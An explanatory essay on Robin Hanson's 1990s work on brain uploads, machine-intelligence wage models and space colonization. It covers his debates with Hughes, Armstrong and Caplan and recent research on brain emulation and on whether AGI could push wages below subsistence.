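# Robin Hanson's early writing on uploads, machine wages and space colonization

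## Background: uploads, wages and Malthus

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In the 1990s he wrote three texts on how competition would affect humanity's descendants. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is an essay about a world in which people can copy human minds into computers. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is a mathematical model of wages and growth once machines can do human jobs, and *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is a model of colonists racing for unclaimed stars. These copied minds, intelligent machines and distant colonies could all multiply much faster than people do now. Hanson wanted to know who would make up such a population and how they would live, and critics such as the bioethicist James Hughes have asked whether he liked the future he described.

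### Hanson's career and the dates of the texts

Hanson came to economics late. After degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, he worked on machine learning at the Lockheed Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989, and then on Bayesian statistics (the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence) at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993, according to his curriculum vitae. The premise of his upload essay is that designing a human-level AI may be extremely hard. The only support he offered was the complexity of the brain and, in a footnote, his impression from those nine years of AI research. He added that many AI researchers disagreed.

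In 1993 Hanson started a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. Over the Christmas break of his first year, he tried applying simple economic theory to what he considered the most important future scenario he could analyze, cheap simulation of brains. He thought speculation about the future drew on plenty of physics and biology but hardly any social science. He recounts this in his closing remarks to *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), a written exchange. He finished the essay in March 1994, and it came out that year in *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped technology would lift human limits such as aging and death. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge were among those who commented on drafts, and many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for the same circle.

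The two formal papers came four years later, while Hanson held a health policy fellowship at Berkeley. He announced the colonization paper on the Extropians list on March 17, 1998, in a post titled *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). A year later he told the list that the planetary science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit it (Hanson 1999, *Burning Cosmic Commons*). It seems never to have appeared there, because his curriculum vitae lists both formal papers under 1998 as neither peer-reviewed nor edited.

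The wage paper is harder to date. It is usually cited as Hanson (2001), *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, but the other evidence all indicates that the model dates from the autumn of 1998. Hanson announced a draft on September 30, 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and his web page of papers gives October 1998. An archived copy has his Berkeley address, which he left in 1999, and cites nothing later than 1998. The address is weak evidence, because his title pages are not reliable for dating. A copy of the colonization paper dated July 1, 1998 names George Mason University, which he joined the following year.

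People on the list also read the draft. Doug Bailey, whom the paper thanks, asked why technology improved at a fixed rate set outside the model instead of responding to economic activity. Hanson (1998) replied that economists agreed less about how to model growth that responds in this way, but the archived version includes a short variation that does so.

Hanson then largely stopped this work. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page from these years, he complained that economists looking more than a few years ahead almost always ignore specific technologies, and he asked whether any publisher wanted a book on the subject. According to his 2007 account, he had learned that economists had little interest in such work, and colleagues or mentors, whom he does not name, advised him that pursuing it would hurt his academic career, even at a department as eclectic as George Mason's. He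 took the advice, worked on other things and got tenure. His book on uploads, *The Age of Em*, appeared in 2016.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. Hanson later called it an "em", short for emulation.

The 1994 essay describes how an upload could be made. Scientists first learn to recognize the brain's working units, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and build a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes when its neighbors act on it. They then take apart one real brain, recording every unit, its internal state and its connections, and run all the unit models together on a computer. If each model is accurate enough, the whole should respond to a question or a sight much as the original person would have, even though nobody involved knows how a brain comes up with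 a joke or a legal argument.

Hanson compared uploading to porting software. A programmer who knows the language an old program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the program works. He compared designing an AI to rewriting the program from scratch. So uploads could come before designed AI if computers became powerful enough, and brain scanning good enough, while people still didn't understand intelligence.

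Hanson claimed only that an upload must act as if it has feelings, so that many people would believe it. He granted that some would doubt whether it feels anything. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity plays an important part in the brain, which would keep the method from working, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely.

Moravec, one of the essay's early readers, expected a different order of events. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he called direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious. He expected robots to progress through reptile, mammal and primate levels of ability and reach human competence between 2030 and 2040. Hanson's wage paper does not depend on who was right, because it deals with machine intelligence in general, meaning any machine able to take over human jobs, whether an upload or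 a designed AI.

### Marginal product and the subsistence wage

The economics relies on a few ideas much older than computers. The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker, and in a competitive market it sets the wage. If one more worker would add 5 to output and the going wage is 4, employers gain by hiring, and they bid against each other until the wage reaches 5. Capital, such as tools and buildings, also has a marginal product. The subsistence wage is the lowest pay on which a worker can keep existing and working. It must cover food and shelter for a human, or roughly the cost of hardware and energy for an upload.

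Suppose a town has a fixed stock of tools, and its output is 100 times the square root of the number of workers. Each new worker increases output, but by less than the one before, because everyone has fewer tools. The subsistence wage is 1.

| Workers | Total output | Wage | Total wages | Left for tool owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 500 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
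| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

If the workforce keeps growing as long as pay exceeds subsistence, it stops at 2,500. The town then produces five times as much as it did with 100 workers, and the wage is a fifth of what it was. The wage column leaves out income from owning tools. Each of the 100 original workers sees their income fall from 5 to 1 if they own no tools, but rise from 10 to 26 if they own all the tools in equal shares.

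Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population growth keeps human incomes near subsistence. When incomes rise above that level, more children survive, but the amount of land stays the same, so crowding pushes incomes back down. Better farming ends up supporting more people without making them richer. Economists call such a world Malthusian. Much of humanity has since left it because output grew faster than population, though Hanson pointed out that a few centuries of rising wealth is only about a dozen generations. Uploads need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories produced hardware for them.

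A machine complements workers when it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does their job instead. For example, carriages complemented horses by making them more useful, and cars later replaced them.

The English economist David Ricardo at first assumed that machinery benefited everyone, but he changed his mind in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). He argued that an employer who has half his men build a machine ends the year with fewer goods to pay wages with. The employer's profit may be as high as before, but he can employ fewer people the next year. Hanson begins the wage paper with this worry, but also notes that machines have since mostly complemented workers, raising the demand for skilled labor. He designed his model to account for both the worry and the later evidence.

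### Which preferences survive

Malthus took people's preferences more or less as given, whereas Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) models how natural selection changes them. Population size is also an outcome of the model. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness under the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. The survivors also behave as if they gave each later generation's average well-being the same weight as their own generation's.

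The reason is that if children inherit their parents' wants, families who prefer leisure to another child shrink as a share of the population. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group multiplies about four and a half times each generation. Starting from one person in ten thousand, in an otherwise stable population, it would outnumber everyone else within seven generations if every child survived, stayed in the group and had as many children. Those are generous assumptions, and the existence of an equilibrium doesn't determine how quickly a population reaches it. Hanson thought the process too slow to matter much for ordinary humans while the economy was changing so quickly, but cheap copying of uploads would remove the delay.

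In *Evolved Preferences*, a 1997 post to the Extropians list, Hanson worried that evolution might change what our descendants want. A rich future civilization might be glorious if people like us ran it, because they would value what we value. But economic work on selection among investors suggested to him that reproduction by copying would favor great patience and a dislike of risk, unlike the impatient young men common in science fiction.

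He also applied Hansson and Stuart's result to space colonization. In *The Great Filter*, an essay he first drafted in 1996 about why we see no signs of alien life, he wrote that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered by others. Both the upload essay and the colonization paper rely on this selection effect, in which the traits that spread fastest take over a population whatever anyone intended. The wage model does not use it; its results follow from falling computer prices and a rapidly growing machine workforce.

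### What "tolerable" could mean

People who argue about these futures often argue past each other, because "tolerable or good" can refer to quite different things.

One question is whether humans alive at the time come out ahead. The example of the town shows how much the answer depends on ownership. A person can be confident that total output will grow without knowing who will hold the shares.

Another question is whether the new minds have lives worth living, which in Hanson's phrase means "better to have existed than not". A subsistence wage does not settle this, because it only covers a worker's upkeep, and a mind earning it might love its work or hate it. If selection favors minds that value life even when it is hard, most of them will report that their lives are worth living, but how much those reports should count is still an open question.

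Another question is whether many poorer lives are better than fewer rich ones. Someone can agree that all 2,500 workers in the crowded town are glad to exist and still think the town of 100 was the better place. In the 1980s, the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very good lives. The claim follows from ranking worlds by their total well-being, and most people who encounter it want to avoid it. When Hughes raised it in their debate, Hanson answered that it had never seemed repugnant to him. He acknowledged that this is a minority view in population ethics. It makes a Malthusian population boom look much better than it otherwise would.

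### AI and brain emulation in 2026

So far, events have not followed the order in Hanson's title. By late 2026 AI systems carry out long software projects with little help and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse. These systems also fit neither side of his comparison between porting a program and rewriting it. Engineers trained large networks on data until the outputs were good, without copying a brain or first working out how intelligence operates. This got around the lack of understanding that Hanson had expected to hold AI back.

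In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a partial emulation of a fruit fly, in which a software replica of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses steers a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the replica cannot form a memory, because the model has no rules for how connections change with experience. This falls well short of Hanson's proposal, which required a model of how each unit changes as well as a map of the wiring. An upload that could not learn would be of little use in most jobs.

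Size is the other obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts a mouse brain at about 70 million neurons and a human brain at 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's. According to Max Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the research funder Wellcome estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that having people check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 toward $1 by 2030, but even at $1 per neuron a human brain would cost around $86 billion. Computing power is less of a constraint. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that large clusters of processors have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though these used simplified biology and weren't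 copied from any real person's brain.

Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. The Transmitter reports in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) that scientists still have to collect the training data, which will take five years, and that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful. The Allen Institute says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human brain emulation will happen, likely in a few decades. On that schedule, the first uploads would enter a job market where capable AI is already widespread.

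## "If Uploads Come First" (1994): copied minds and falling wages

Hanson's 1994 argument depends on a job market without competition from human-level AI. If programmers cannot yet write such AI, machines may beat people at many tasks, but the economy still depends on human intelligence, and losing a good part of the human labor would mean losing a good part of the output. Most wealth in such a world consists of people's ability to work, and they keep working even if the median worker is fabulously rich by present standards. Hanson contrasted this with owning loyal human-level AIs, which he compared to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, leaving the owner hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

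Uploads enter this economy as additional human labor. Their number depends on the supply of hardware, whether anyone will pay for copies, and whether anyone will agree to be copied.

### The contract lawyer and her copies

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson supposed she might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

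If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy needs no starting money. It can borrow the price of its brain and body from a lender who expects to make a profit, then repay the loan out of its wages. The original may enjoy the company of copies but dislike competing with them for work. She weighs both and keeps making copies until expected income falls to the lowest level at which she would still agree to make another.

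Suppose the going wage for lawyers is 100 a year, and three uploaded lawyers would copy themselves as long as each copy earned at least 40, 25 and 12 respectively, including enough to cover loan repayments. All three start making copies, which pushes the wage down. The first stops when the wage reaches 40 and the second when it reaches 25, but the third continues until it falls to 12, regardless of what the average lawyer would have accepted. More contract lawyers are then at work than before, but a large fraction of them are copies of the third lawyer, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

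Hanson added in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. This condition matters because he also expected families of copies to behave rather like software companies. Training a mind for a new trade costs far more than copying it afterward, so a family might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the cost of training. It might also control prices by stopping members from copying themselves. Wages should therefore fall furthest in trades where several rival families have the skills.

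Other obstacles would slow the fall in wages. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors should keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work. People learn most jobs by watching coworkers, and the first uploads' coworkers would move at ordinary human speed. Hanson didn't think any of this would protect a trade for long. Even where no upload had the right training, lenders would fund copies to learn the work if the wage covered the cost.

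### Selection and the end of "frills"

Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence pay, so the population boom would end early if values stayed the same. Hanson did not expect them to. As wages fall, more uploads decide that further copies aren't worth making, and capable people who value life even when it is hard become a larger share of the population. Lenders speed up this change because the candidates most likely to repay them are able people with extreme or pliable values.

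He also wrote that investors might try to change an upload's values directly, with something like drugs or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same saved mind until it worked. He said he did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. But he thought someone would use such methods if they were effective.

Copies cost money, so Hanson reasoned that the lineage whose wealth grows fastest would spread the most in the long run. He therefore didn't conclude that uploads would end up as poor as possible. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind, and so eventually do those who copy themselves to excess because they enjoy it. If one lineage has twice the wealth of another but earns only its upkeep, while the poorer one's wealth grows by 10 percent a year, the poorer lineage will be ahead within eight years.

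Hanson used "frills" to mean consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-term productivity. A holiday that leaves a lawyer no better at her work is a frill, but training and the rest that keeps her sharp are not. Selection should therefore push living standards toward the point where another dollar spent on comfort earns as much as another dollar spent on copies or skills. That point may be well above bare survival, but life there need not be pleasant, because leisure would last only as long as it supported productivity.

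Hanson applied the same reasoning to death. An upload might be able to make a copy that would probably run out of money and lose its hardware, but could pay off hugely. Many people would refuse to create someone who would probably die. Others might see the loss as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since only the experiences since copying would disappear. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread. He also expected very few children, because an investor could copy a trained adult at once. In his closing remarks to the 2007 debate, he added that uploaded men might far outnumber uploaded women, because he expected copies to come from top achievers, who were mostly men at the time.

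### Hanson's defense of the outcome

Hanson accepted uploads mainly because he expected total wealth to rise. Ordinary people's skills would lose market value, but the combined value of land, company shares, the uploads' skills and everything else would grow. Nearly everyone could therefore gain, provided that people whose wages collapse have a claim on that other wealth.

Hanson argued that most humans could stop working and still get richer if they held roughly the same mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if a large enough part of upload wages went toward repaying loans. Someone whose only asset is a skill would be in trouble. Hanson suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for mutual fund shares, but he admitted that they might not bother and might later demand that politicians fix their mistake. Repayment would also depend on the law.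 For example, lenders might need permission to deny a loan to an upload because another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted.

For the uploads themselves, Hanson's defense relies on choice. Copying makes each copy poorer, but the original has shown that she prefers many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This argument works well for the lawyer's first copy, who wakes up with the values of a woman who has just agreed to the arrangement, but less well for the uploaded lawyers who declined to copy themselves, because they lost their livelihood without ever choosing a lower wage.

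Hanson thought a ban would merely delay uploads unless governments enforced it worldwide, and perhaps even then. He also thought delay would increase inequality, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then be cheap to copy and very fast from the start, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. If voters insisted on action, he thought politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers. Total wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads. In another footnote, he conceded that, counted per copy, this policy would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

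Hanson was more worried about segregation. He observed that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall, whereas slaves and ethnic minorities who live apart have rebelled. He therefore argued that uploads should live and work among humans and use the same financial institutions. Treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, he thought, and so might unusually heavy taxes. Avoiding such taxes limits how much compensation his own proposal could raise. He wrote that humans who did not want to be copied in large numbers should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a shrinking share of both wealth and population.

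### The debate with James Hughes

Hughes read this as advocacy. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he called the upload world a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson objected on a transhumanist mailing list in March 2006. In the exchange that followed, Hughes asked how the scenario differed from "a radical Social Darwinism", since selection would remove every upload who might want a union or a minimum wage and leave those content with subsistence. He also doubted that owning stock would protect most people, and asked Hanson to consider those who live on a few dollars a day.

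Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition and pay everyone a basic income. He proposed a fifty-hour limit on the working week and a rule that uploads must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment. He also favored limits on copying. He argued that possible future people have no rights, so preventing a copy from being made wrongs nobody.

Hanson answered that he had mainly written a forecast. Economists usually begin with the simplest model, which tends to have little regulation, and then vary it to see what particular policies would do. He denied being a libertarian or having predicted a ruling class of rich uploads. Hughes eventually accepted that Hanson's purpose had been academic but remained skeptical that the essay was free of value judgments. He had some reason to be skeptical, since the essay ends by encouraging technologists to help speed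 up uploading. Hanson later granted, in *Disagreement Case Study* (2007), that his text might have a subtext he wasn't conscious of.

Hanson and Hughes disagreed more deeply about limits on copying. Hanson argued that upload wages could stay far above the cost of making uploads only if most uploads were prevented from existing. He thought that creating someone with a life worth living is a good act, just as he was glad that others had created him. To him, this counted morally against preventing vast numbers of such lives, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh it. Hughes asked whether this amounted to the repugnant conclusion, and Hanson, who had never found that conclusion repugnant, agreed that uploads were a concrete case of it. Someone who shares Hughes's view of possible people can reject Hanson's moral objection to limiting copies and still accept all the economics.

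Redistribution raised a similar difficulty. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, and Hanson asked who the poor would be. A million copies of one lawyer may each be very poor while their clan is very rich. A human would have a much higher income than any one copy but would also need far more to stay alive. Hughes conceded that the question of clans was serious, and wondered about a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and the other representing bodies.

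Hanson then gave an example of how hard a minimum wage would be to enforce. In it, hardware for one upload costs $1 a year and the minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, but he could secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him.

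Smith saves up to $990,000 a year by cheating. If inspectors caught one in a hundred such businesses each year, the fine would have to exceed $99 million to deter him. At a legal wage of $10, he would save only $90,000, and a fine of a little over $9 million would deter him. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation holding upload wages above ten times their unregulated level.

Hanson thought that to do better, governments might have to inspect every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. They would also have to close down any "free wage zones" abroad, which would require global governance. Hughes agreed about global governance and thought surveillance would become cheap. He pointed out that a tracker in each car could stop every speeding driver, which police can't do. He also praised Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single world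 authority able to restrain competition.

### Wanting to live and living well

Hanson's moral case requires uploads to have lives worth living, and he thinks they would, mainly because they would value being alive. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in an online exchange with him. Armstrong argued that competition multiplies uploads who want to live, whatever their lives are like, so their desire to live doesn't show that their lives are good.

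People can crave things they don't enjoy, as many addicts do. If lenders and employers copied only minds with a fierce attachment to life, those minds would say they were glad to exist whether they were miserable or content, so their testimony would be weak evidence of their well-being. Asking whether they wanted more copies of themselves wouldn't help much, because selection would favor that wish too.

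Hanson replied that nearly all animals and most humans have lived under similar pressure. He argued that people who think those lives weren't worth living must regard people like themselves as rare exceptions, and may wonder whether their own existence justifies all the suffering that led to it. He added that copies could be ended frequently without terror, depending on their psychology and how they thought about it. When another participant asked him to compare the upload world with life now, he said that adding trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway sounded good to him.

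Armstrong said he would have preferred earlier people to have had better lives rather than for there to have been more of them. He denied that he only wanted descendants like himself, and said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians or men if that avoided a world with a lot of death and little individual choice.

Hanson's reply shows that Armstrong's doubt is hard to confine to uploads, because natural selection also gave humans their desire to live, but it doesn't show that the doubt is mistaken. Hanson's case would be stronger with evidence that contented workers produce at least as much as miserable ones, because competition would then not tend to eliminate contentment. Hanson later had much the same argument with the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague at George Mason.

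### *The Age of Em* and Bryan Caplan's criticism

*The Age of Em* (2016) develops the scenario at book length, with wages near subsistence and most humans living comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Hanson describes daily life in much more detail than he did in 1994. Poor ems would work most of the time, but they need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, entertainment would be excellent, and poverty would carry less shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Ems could also expect a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. By the reasoning of the 1994 paper, though, such a retirement would be a frill unless the promise of it made ems work better.

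Hanson reminded nervous readers that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Caplan answered on Econlib, an economics website, that no middle-class parent would take comfort in hearing this about their own child.

While writing the book, Hanson had compared people who reject such a future to parents thinking of disowning a child. In a passage that appears in *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to a book by Bostrom, he urged them to study how these descendants would see their own lives before deciding whether to disown them. If they still wanted to, he could not confidently call them wrong.

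Caplan pressed Hanson for his own values and posted the answers on Econlib (2016). On a scale from 0 (the worst future) to 10 (the best), Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the em era, and 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after that. Caplan was appalled, but Hanson responded that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the whole future is at stake. He also insisted that his values had no bearing on the quality of the book.

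Caplan doubted that ems would be conscious at all, but he argued that even on Hanson's own terms the book made their lives sound too good. He asked why their creators wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain or death. Hanson had written that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan thought employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He argued that Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and that fear of execution motivated them powerfully. In July he added on Econlib (2016) that copying would make threats more effective, because an employer could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and then punish every other copy that fell short.

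In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that none of the dozens of productivity articles he had used claimed that tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. He added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like the docile, "robot-like" workers Caplan expected employers to copy. After reading up on the economics of slavery, he wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still saw no reason why all ems would be slaves. Caplan thought they would be because most humans wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and because humans would at first control which brains they copied and what happened to the copies.

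Studies of today's workers can't settle this, because no employer has ever been able to copy, test and restart an employee. Whether an em can legally be owned matters just as much. Hanson's contract lawyer can turn down the loan, so her decision to copy herself is evidence of what she prefers. But an em with an owner cannot refuse, and the number of its copies reflects only what the owner wants. Hanson recognized this danger in the case of theft in 1994, when he warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves.

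## "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" (2001): when machines lower wages

In Hanson's wage model, a machine earns the same whether it is free or owned. Investors build a machine worker only if they expect to recover its cost from its wages, which they can do by owning the machine or by lending to it. Hanson leaves out the machines' values and what their lives are like.

### How the price of computers sets the wage

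Hanson starts from a textbook formula for the economy's output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output per year and A is the general level of technology. L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. If α is .25, for example, 1 percent more labor adds about a quarter of a percent to output. Hanson assumes the three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling all the inputs produces less than double the output.

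Total labor is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. These machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, while ordinary computers complement them.

The wage equals labor's marginal product, which in this formula is αY/L. As long as machine workers cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Anything that raises output per person, including cheaper ordinary computers, then raises wages by the same percentage.

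Computer prices keep falling, so someone who buys a computer must earn the going interest rate plus enough to cover its loss in value. Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent, and computer prices are falling by 35 percent a year. The computer must then earn about $400 a year, or the buyer would do better to wait. At these rates, the required earnings stay at 40 percent of the price as it falls.

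Hanson prices machine workers like any other computer, so nobody builds them while labor earns less than $400. When the wage reaches $400, investors start building them, and they build more whenever the wage would otherwise rise further. This ties the wage to the price of a computer. When that price has fallen to $500, the wage is $200 for humans and machines alike. Wages could avoid this fall only if interest rates rose very rapidly, but Hanson holds them constant because steady growth requires it.

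Hanson wrote that if machines could subsist on less than humans, wages "might well fall below human subsistence levels".

### Output doubling every 18 months

When the economy grows steadily, the model gives this growth rate:

growth of Y = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall of P) / (1 − β − γ)

In Hanson's example, α is .25, β is .5 and γ is .02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Without machine workers, growth is (1 + .25 × 1.5 + .02 × 34.7) / .48, or 4.3 percent a year.

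Once machines do the work, labor's exponent of .25 moves from the human term to the computer term. Growth becomes (1 + .27 × 34.7) / .23, or 45 percent a year. Part of the jump comes from the numerator, because computers get cheaper much faster than the human population grows. The rest comes from the denominator, because investors can now turn extra output into more machine workers as well as more factories, and those workers produce still more output.

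Hanson also considered the exception that some customers might pay for the status of being served by a real human. If such services keep the human share at .05 instead of letting it drop to zero, growth is somewhat slower, but wages can rise with output again. Wages would first fall, because the human share would have dropped to a fifth of what it was, and would take about five years to recover at the new growth rate.

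| | No machine workers | Machines in all jobs | Some human-only services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Workforce doubles in | 46 years | 10 months | 13 months |
| Human wage | rises 2.8% a year | halves every 2 years | falls, then rises about 30% a year |

The growth figures are sensitive to modeling choices. In the variation where technology improves with production experience, shifting less than 1 percent of output from human to machine labor cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Shifting a full 1 percent makes growth accelerate continually, with no steady rate. Hanson therefore used fixed rates of technological progress to keep his estimates conservative. The fall in wages is less sensitive to these choices because it follows from the price of computers.

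Hanson expected readers to find 45 percent growth absurd, so he cited his separate study of long-run economic history, whose median projection had the world economy shifting to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That shift has not come. World output has lately grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years, while doubling in two years takes 41 percent a year. Hanson had said the projection was very uncertain, and a delay of a year or two does not rule out a later shift, but the projected date no longer supports his argument.

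He also noted that 2025 was about when hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap. The total amount of hardware matters too. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) estimates the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the world's computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people in the human workforce.

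### The moving border between human and machine jobs

In the simplest model, machines become able to do every human job at once. Hanson's next version ranks jobs from 0 to 1 by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do all the jobs below a border, b, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up. Every job complements the others, so a computer that displaces a bookkeeper makes the remaining human workers more valuable.

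At the border, an employer is indifferent between hiring a human and using computers. If one person there does the work of three computers, the person earns three times what a computer earns. In general:

human wage = human advantage at the border × earnings of a computer

As computers get cheaper, they pull wages down, but humans also move into jobs where their advantage over machines is larger, so wages can rise for a long time. If that advantage has a limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and grows quickly enough toward the last jobs left to humans, wages can keep rising.

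Hanson showed how fast the border might move. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way along the line as in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but the wage falls by about a quarter, because a computer's labor costs a quarter of what it did and the human advantage at the border has only tripled.

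*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two similar opposing effects near full automation. Labor income falls as fewer tasks are left that only humans can do, but rises as technology makes people better at the tasks they keep. Humans may keep physical work the longest. In an example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines take over cognitive work after about eleven and a half years, while physical work supports labor's share of output for much longer. That share still falls to zero within a century if enough computing power can eventually do the physical work, and it stays positive only if some of the work can never be automated.

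### Must wages fall?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches Hanson's conclusion by reasoning from scarcity instead of computer prices. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. AGIs might at first multiply faster than anyone can build railways and factories, leaving each worker with less equipment. Barnett thinks rapid innovation could outweigh this effect for many years.

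He doesn't think innovation can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, more and more AGIs must share the same land and energy, and each additional worker adds less. Land that grows food can also hold computers, so AGIs could drive up its price until a human's wage no longer buys enough to eat. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

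Economists often answer such arguments with comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains by specializing and trading. Barnett replies that the principle guarantees humans useful work, but not wages high enough to live on.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, finds that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. In his model, as in Hanson's, people earn what it would cost to have a machine do their work. But if machines can do all essential work and nothing else is scarce, doubling computing power doubles output, so each unit of computing power keeps its value. Wages level off while output keeps growing, so labor's share of output falls toward zero.

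Restrepo supports this with a thought experiment. A small group of workers, representative of the whole workforce, leaves the AGI economy and produces things as people did before AGI. The group can make as much as it used to earn. If its members were earning less than that in the AGI economy, their departure would raise total output, which is impossible if markets allocate everyone efficiently. So they must be earning at least as much as before.

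The argument fails if the group needs farmland that machine owners also want, because the workers still know how to farm but can no longer afford the rent. Restrepo acknowledges that his result assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett assumes that some essential resources will stay scarce, and Hanson in effect does too, because his exponents add up to less than 1.

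Making them add up to 1 would not stop wages from falling in Hanson's model, though wages would fall more slowly than computer prices. Machine workers would still get cheaper faster than the buildings and equipment they use, and their growing numbers would push up the return on that equipment. The pessimists and optimists therefore differ on whether human workers depend on anything that stays scarce while machine workers become abundant.

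Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that Restrepo's assumption holds, noting that resources such as rare earth minerals might run short. They also point out that he compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so they could lose from the rest of the transition even if his proof is right. Wages have tended to fall where machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their marginal product.

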